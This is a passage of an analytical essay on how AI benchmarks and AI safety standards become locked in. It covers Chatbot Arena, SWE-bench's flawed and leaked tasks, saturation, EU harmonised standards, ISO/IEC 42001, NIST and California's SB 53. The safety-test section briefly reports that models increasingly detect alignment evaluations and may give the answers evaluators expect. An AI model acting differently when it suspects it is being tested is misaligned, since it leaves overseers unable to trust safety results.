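Both parties had something at stake. The critics included researchers at Cohere Labs, part of a company whose models Arena had tested before release, and the operators were defending their own product. The operators nevertheless promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. By the same rough calculation, the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would still score about ten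 points too high at 3,000 votes.

Unlike a song, a leading benchmark can be repaired in response to criticism. Popularity also makes Arena's ratings more precise, because they are based on more votes. A rival leaderboard with better rules but a quarter of the votes would have error bars twice as wide, and could remove that disadvantage only by attracting more visitors. Repairs and increasing returns therefore both strengthen Arena's lead, but the repairs at least make it a better benchmark.

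### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

The software test SWE-bench Verified was at first very similar to the invented benchmark B. Each task gives a model a real fault report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaner subset. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the subset kept 500 of them. It soon became a standard part of model announcements, apparently because it was better than the original.

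By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose another name.

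The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used one model to question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the wording for some tasks. The questioning model had the answers, so its questions could have revealed them, but OpenAI used a second check to rule this out in the strongest cases. Google's model produced one repair, including line numbers, from the task's ID number alone.

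These findings make high scores hard to interpret. About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84%. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed a score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. That score means failing only 25 tasks, so the model must have passed at least about 57 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

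Popularity only partly explains the benchmark's flaws. The faulty tests existed from the start. The code was also public and likely to end up in training data whether or not anyone used the benchmark, though wide discussion of the tasks gave models more opportunities to learn the answers. Leaked answers strengthen lock-in by raising scores, which makes the benchmark more attractive to advertise even as it becomes less valid, but they also weaken it by bringing scores closer to the ceiling, where the benchmark stops being useful.

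| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI releases SWE-bench Verified |
| February 2026 | OpenAI stops reporting it and recommends another version, SWE-bench Pro |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's published scores still include Verified, beside Pro |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's system card reports Pro and two other SWE-bench versions, but no longer Verified |

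Two major developers had thus dropped Verified within about seven months of OpenAI's announcement. R&D World's table has no Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Anthropic already lacked one of the most important comparisons for its own score. Anthropic may have dropped the benchmark for that reason, because of the flaws, or because a score of 95% left little room for improvement. The research organisation Epoch AI still lists the test on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but labels it "Flawed".

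This history counts against premise 4, that nothing outside the process removes the leader. It doesn't test premise 2, because Verified never owed its position to a narrow, accidental lead. The company that created Verified also ended its dominance, and few critics of a benchmark have that much influence.

### A successor with the same faults

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, and OpenAI found fewer leaked answers in it. But its makers also drew tasks from the history of existing programs, and many tasks again had overly strict tests or incomplete instructions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. A user's separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench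 Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That user reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply, so a popular benchmark doesn't always get fixed when users find errors.

Anthropic still reported Pro in September 2026, alongside several newer tests. DeepSWE consists of 113 tasks written from scratch, which should prevent leaks at first. But Anthropic notes that DeepSWE's hidden tests often fit a single reference solution, and that valid solutions can fail them. No coding benchmark had clearly taken Verified's place.

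Individual benchmarks may therefore come and go while a way of building them persists. An experiment on images suggests how popularity could contribute to this. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), 1,008 participants made images as well as choosing them. They saw up to 12 recent black-and-white images of 256 pixels each, picked one, changed between one and 24 of its pixels, and added the result to the collection. They were asked to make something that later participants would pick.

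The experiment had 128 separate collections, which ran for 60 rounds each. In half of the collections, participants saw how often earlier participants had picked each image. Success was again more unequal where people saw the counts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61. But the counts also affected what people made. Participants who saw them changed fewer pixels, and the odds that they turned an image into something fundamentally different were 16% lower. They more often extended an existing pattern, and their collections were less varied.

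In the first 48 rounds, independent raters found images made when counts were visible less attractive and less creative. In the last 12 rounds, the difference shrank and may have reversed, though chance could explain a reversal of that size. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that small changes slow improvement at first but later protect good images from damage.

Benchmark makers also want others to adopt their work, and they can see which tests succeed. The many versions of SWE-bench look a little like the cautious edits in the experiment, but there are other explanations. A new version can reuse existing code and a name that readers know, and writing hundreds of programming tasks from scratch takes much more work than changing 24 pixels. If visible popularity does make benchmark makers more cautious, any single version would be easier to replace with a similar one, but a defect shared by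 all the versions would be harder to escape because fewer people would build a benchmark without it.

### How long a leader lasts

Leading benchmarks now saturate quickly. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That benchmark still has plenty of room for improvement, but at this pace even a hard test may be useful for only a few years.

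Unlike railway gauges and keyboard layouts, benchmarks stop being useful once they no longer separate the best models, so an inferior one is very unlikely to dominate for as long as QWERTY has. It could still lead for its whole useful life and do all the damage it can. For example, A might stop separating the best models after 18 months without B overtaking it in that time.

Rapid progress also makes it harder to organise a move to a better test. Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but he predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026. If the forty organisations in the earlier example underestimated progress by as much, they could waste money on a switch to B that they expected to be profitable. They may reasonably prefer to keep A and add B to their tables.

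Defects that make tasks impossible can even keep a benchmark in use after a sound test of the same difficulty would have reached its ceiling, because scores still appear to have room to rise. When scores on SWE-bench Verified levelled off near 80%, the remaining tasks looked hard, but many were broken.

Saturation does not automatically remove a benchmark from use, either. Anthropic's September table still includes ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, on which all four models listed scored between 96.5% and 98.5%. For other benchmarks, developers release harder versions under the same name. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 42.0% on version 4.0, which also fixed a problem with time limits. Scores on the new version cannot be compared with old ones. Readers' loyalty to the name does no harm if the developers improve the benchmark's validity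 as well as its difficulty.

Chatbot Arena is harder to saturate because its ratings compare models with each other and have no maximum. Its rankings would lose their value only if visitors could no longer tell the best models apart.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that leading benchmarks had largely saturated by the middle of 2026, and that the field usually responds with new benchmarks and seldom asks whether benchmarks should guide research so heavily. They worry that ideas which don't raise a score will disappear before anyone finds a use for them. Saturation shortens lock-in, but lock-in can happen again because each replacement benchmark starts a new contest in which luck may decide an early lead.

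### Near-perfect scores on safety tests

A company gains little from advertising that its model passes a programming test every leading model passes, but it may still want to report that its model passes every test for bias. Safety benchmarks can therefore stay in use after they stop showing differences between models. The table of contents of Anthropic's September card still lists the bias test BBQ.

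An old safety test can still be useful when models already score near the maximum, because a newer model may do worse. According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. A developer can find such a decline only by running the same tests on each model.

A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is bad news. If the test is saturated, the developer needs a harder one to learn how dangerous the model is, and so has a reason to replace the old test. For example, one of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model without safeguards can run an influence campaign with AI agents. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the targets were simulated people.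 Lock-in is more likely for tests of good behaviour, where a perfect score looks like success.

Those tests can also lose validity without any visible change in their scores, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but OpenAI has warned that models which notice a test may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

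If that happens, a safety benchmark can become inferior after everyone has adopted it, even if no early accident or bad choice led to its adoption. Its scores may even improve as they become less informative. Models may find heavily used tests especially easy to recognise because more examples of them reach the training data, although a new test that looks artificial could have the same problem. A company that suspects its test has stopped working can switch to a new one, but then it loses the comparison with earlier models, which was a good reason to keep the old test.

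## Safety standards, auditors and the law

A developer that no longer trusts a safety test can drop it at the next model release. A safety standard is harder to drop, because it shapes how the whole company assigns responsibility, keeps records and responds to faults, and because auditors and customers rely on it too.

The law can strengthen a standard's position, but legal rules differ in whether popularity matters. The main EU rule gives companies an advantage for following an official standard, even if few others follow it. Some American rules favour widely recognised standards, so popularity itself gives a standard a legal advantage under those rules.

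### What companies and auditors invest

A company can add a benchmark to a results table within days, but it usually builds only one compliance system. Two systems could give the same engineer conflicting instructions about when to report a fault. A company that wants a second certificate will therefore probably adapt its existing system, so its first standard will influence how it meets the next one.

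Advisers also invest in existing standards. EY's *AI ACT生效* (2026), written for Chinese companies that sell in Europe, recommends a management system that combines ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO 37301, a general standard for legal compliance. It also presents EY's software, which classifies a product's risk, lists the company's duties under the EU AI Act and reviews the evidence the company uploads. EY has a reason to keep recommending the standards it built its method on. But a new standard gives advisers and auditors new courses and assessments to sell, so they may prefer adding standards to replacing them.

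Auditors may also prefer a standard that is easy to apply. Suppose standard A requires a list of documents, while standard B requires the auditor to judge whether a company's tests would detect a dangerous ability. If a serious accident happens after the company passes its audit, an auditor who used A can show that every document was there, while one who used B has to defend a judgement that proved wrong. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and it may find A cheaper and more predictable. Both could prefer A whatever others had chosen, even if compliance with B was a better sign of safety.

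Pressure from customers does depend on popularity. A purchasing department that has learned what one certificate covers may ask suppliers for it by name. A supplier with a better but unfamiliar certificate then has to explain it to each customer.

Following common practice can also help a company in court. American negligence law treats industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but that evidence isn't conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most of the company's competitors didn't supply radios either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available safety device.

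A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers firmer protection. A company that discovers its own violation, for example through an internal review, has a defence if it substantially complies with a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. An excellent but little-known framework might not qualify.

### How a European standard gets its legal force

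The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

When the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that meet it gain a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authorities, who must treat the system as complying with the law unless they can show otherwise. Article 40 of the Act limits the presumption to the duties that the standard covers.

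For systems that identify people by their bodies or faces, a harmonised standard can also save the provider the cost of an outside audit. Article 43 lets a provider that has fully applied the relevant standards assess its own system. Otherwise, the provider must use a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to assess products.

The European Commission described most of the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

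1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on particular legal duties. For high-risk AI it named ten areas, from data quality to cybersecurity.
2. **Drafting.** Experts who join through their national standards bodies write the text in a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend and comment but have no vote.
3. **Enquiry and vote.** National standards bodies comment on the draft and vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote at this stage, according to Longterm Wiki.
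4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the standard satisfies the request and gives the level of protection that the law requires.
5. **Citation.** If the Commission approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.
6. **Objection.** The European Parliament or a member state can later object that the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation.

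The first AI standard took almost three and a half years from request to citation. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, and from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and moves the deadline to August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also miss |
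| June 2026 | The European Parliament approves the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products |

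By October 2026 EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act. It describes how providers of AI systems can set up and maintain the quality management system required by Article 17 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A company that follows it still has to find its own way to show, for example, that its data and human oversight are good enough.

Some suppliers promoted the legal benefit before it existed. On 23 July, BSI, the British standards body, announced in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard provides a presumption of conformity. The citation that created the presumption came twelve weeks later.

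### A committee instead of a crowd

A harmonised standard's legal advantage doesn't grow with its popularity. The presumption of conformity is as strong when five companies use EN 18286 as when 5,000 do. Like a fixed default setting in a benchmark tool, it makes an option more attractive regardless of how many others choose it. If the presumption is the only reason most companies use a standard, that majority is not lock-in, even if the standard turns out to be weak.

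A committee decides which standard becomes official before most companies have chosen one, so a narrow accidental lead among adopters does not settle the matter. Whose preferences prevail in the committee matters more. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, but the Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing them.

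On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Participants include consumer groups as well as large companies. ANEC, a consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But a list of participants doesn't show how much influence each had, and without a public record outsiders can't easily tell whether a weak clause came from a technical disagreement or from a company that wanted less work.

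A committee's early choice can still spread to later standards. Some companies must comply with both the AI Act and another product law, such as the one on medical devices. The final text of the Digital Omnibus, on EUR-Lex, says the Commission should request standards for these companies, which should build on the harmonised standards already cited. A poor definition in an early standard could therefore reappear in several later ones, and correcting it would mean revising them all.

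The same law gives established auditors a head start. Notified bodies that already assess other products may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Article 32 also presumes that a body is fit to audit if it meets the relevant harmonised standards.

### Leading models in Europe and California

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no harmonised standard, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow the Code has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, although the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

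The Code became more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office began to enforce the rules for these models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

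Developers are already investing in this temporary arrangement. Commitment 8 of the Code requires them to divide responsibility for serious risks into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the wording of this one commitment and adds a detailed checklist. A company that reorganises its management around the four roles has a reason to want any later standard to keep them, so the Code could shape the permanent standard.

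Developers could resist the peer pressure to sign. By August 2025 most leading Western developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law doesn't prescribe a standard, but the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A violation can cost up to $1 million.

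SB 53's phrase about industry consensus gives popularity some legal weight, because a developer has to explain how it deals with practices that its rivals share, though it doesn't have to adopt them all. The law also makes departures fairly easy, since a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Compared with the EU's presumption, the Californian rule does less to support any particular standard and more to support common industry practice.

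### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

The two best-known general standards for managing AI risks are ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, both from 2023. They look like rivals, but they do different jobs:

| | What it asks of a company | Who checks | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system with an AI policy, named responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and corrections | Certification bodies, if the company wants a certificate | No presumption under the AI Act |
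| NIST framework | Nothing binding; it suggests outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | Can support a defence in Texas |
| EN 18286 | A quality management system designed for the AI Act | The company or, for some systems, a notified body | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |

A company can use the NIST framework to work out which risks a product poses and how to measure them, then use ISO/IEC 42001 to make sure someone does this work regularly and keeps records. NIST has published a "crosswalk", a table that matches its suggestions to the ISO standard's clauses. A company might still choose only one of them because its budget is small or because a contract requires only one.

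Neither limits how dangerous a model may be. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a working process for managing AI, so two certified companies could reach very different decisions about releasing the same model.

Adoption figures are too poor to show which standard is more widely used. Companies announce their certificates, as Amazon Web Services did in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, but these announcements don't provide a total. The NIST framework has no certificates, so any company can claim to use it. A survey would therefore probably make it look more widely used than a count based on outside checks would. The Commission announced that more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice, but that code covers the labelling of AI-generated content, not model safety.

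There is also no good basis for calling either one inferior. Showing that would require evidence on outcomes, such as whether companies that adopt one later have fewer serious incidents than similar companies that adopt the other. Even this comparison could mislead, since companies that seek a certificate may already be more careful, and companies with better monitoring may report more incidents because they notice more.

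### Can law break lock-in?

Separate companies find it hard to coordinate a switch, but a government can set the same date for all of them, as regulators eventually did for LIBOR. EN 18286, the European standard for AI quality management, is a partial example. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, while CEN and CENELEC were still working on EN 18286, and European bodies generally prefer to adopt international standards. The Commission still wanted a separate European standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The ISO standard therefore did not gain a place in EU law, despite a head start of two and a half years.

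Companies that want the presumption of conformity now have a reason to adopt EN 18286, but many will probably keep their ISO certificates too. Law can therefore help a newer standard gain users, but this case is not evidence that it can displace an established one.

Law is much less suited to replacing an official standard with a slightly better one. Only the Parliament and member states can formally object to a harmonised standard, and they have to show that it fails to satisfy the law. The existence of a better standard is not a ground for withdrawing an adequate one. An auditor who finds a defect has to persuade the Parliament or a member state to object. The Commission says it has no power over a standard's technical content as long as the text follows the proper procedure and fits the law.

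Late standards also delayed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the delay in preparing the standards, together with late national arrangements, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment by 16 months and those for AI inside products by 12 months. A regulator that wants to abandon a bad standard may also have to wait, because companies will ask for a replacement before they give up the old one.

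### Revisions and mappings

Standards can be revised. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 is due for review by the end of 2028, and NIST plans a formal review of its framework by the same year. A revision can move a whole market. When ISO revised its information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in October 2022, certified companies had three years to switch to the new edition before their old certificates became invalid, so each company knew the others would also have to switch to stay certified.

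A review every five years is a reasonable safeguard for rules about management. For example, a requirement to name the person responsible for a release decision will still make sense when models are far more capable. The same schedule is a poor safeguard for rules about how to test a model, because a leading AI benchmark can become useless in two years, and a test named in a standard may be out of date before the standard is published. A standard can avoid part of this problem by stating what the tests must establish and leaving the choice of tests to a list that experts update more often.

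EU law also delays the move to an improved standard, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the edition cited in the Official Journal. A company that switches to a better edition before the Commission cites it gives up some legal certainty.

Revisions also tend to preserve a standard's basic approach. The people who know a standard best and are most likely to revise it have often built their work around it. They are therefore good at repairing its clauses but less likely to conclude that the field should use a different standard.

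Mappings between standards make switching easier. *EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) compares 31 items in the Act with Saxton's own framework of controls for companies that use AI. By his assessment, the framework fully meets 17 items, partly meets 13 and deliberately leaves one out. A company that already followed the framework would have work left on 14 items, or 45%. This is one practitioner's judgement of his own product, but it gives an idea of how much work a mapping can save.

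Saxton drafted the mapping with AI assistance and reviewed it the next day, so making one no longer takes long. Checking that a company does what its documents describe still takes time, and a mapping can't make customers accept an unfamiliar certificate. Mappings therefore help most with paperwork. They can even strengthen the leading standard if every new one has to be explained in the leader's terms.

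### Agreeing early or waiting

A mediocre common standard may be better than none. If twenty developers each write their own, an auditor has to learn twenty documents and customers can't compare the results. Auditors can train for a common standard and regulators can enforce it, even if it is crude.

The European delays support this argument. Without standards, companies got more time to find the best practices, but the duties themselves were also postponed, so people affected by automated hiring and lending will wait longer for the Act's protection. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the postponement partly to the wish to have standards and guidance ready before the duties begin. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk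 systems and that better-prepared standards would not fix that.

Waiting to set a standard also has advantages. While companies use different methods, researchers can compare them and find out which ones catch problems. Once all companies follow the same procedure, researchers can no longer make that comparison, and every company will miss any danger the procedure doesn't cover. An early standard can also reduce safety if companies with stricter practices relax them to the common minimum, or if customers think a certificate guarantees more than it does.

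A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that scattered practice prevents s serious incidents a year, an early standard prevents e, and a better standard that will be ready after W years of waiting prevents b. The early standard gains e − s incidents a year during the wait. But if it delays adoption of the better one by a further D years, it loses b − e in each of them. Early agreement is worthwhile when

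D < W × (e − s) / (b − e)

In an invented example, scattered practice prevents 2 incidents a year, an early standard prevents 5, and a better standard, available after a two-year wait, prevents 8. The early standard is worthwhile if it delays the better one by less than two years. If scattered practice prevents 4 incidents a year instead of 2, the limit drops to eight months. If scattered practice prevents more incidents than the early standard, agreeing early has no benefit.

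The wait is easy to underestimate. CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver their standards, and the Commission cited the first one 18 months after that deadline. If W in the example turns out to be four years instead of two, the early standard can delay its successor by up to four years and still be worthwhile.

Legislators have more control over D. They could give an early standard's legal benefits an expiry date, renewable only if someone shows that the standard still works. They could also allow companies to use an alternative if an independent assessor finds it at least as protective. Both measures would reduce certainty, which is much of what companies want from a standard. That loss may not be worthwhile for management procedures that change slowly, but a short expiry date seems the better choice for tests of dangerous abilities, where methods change with every generation of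 models.
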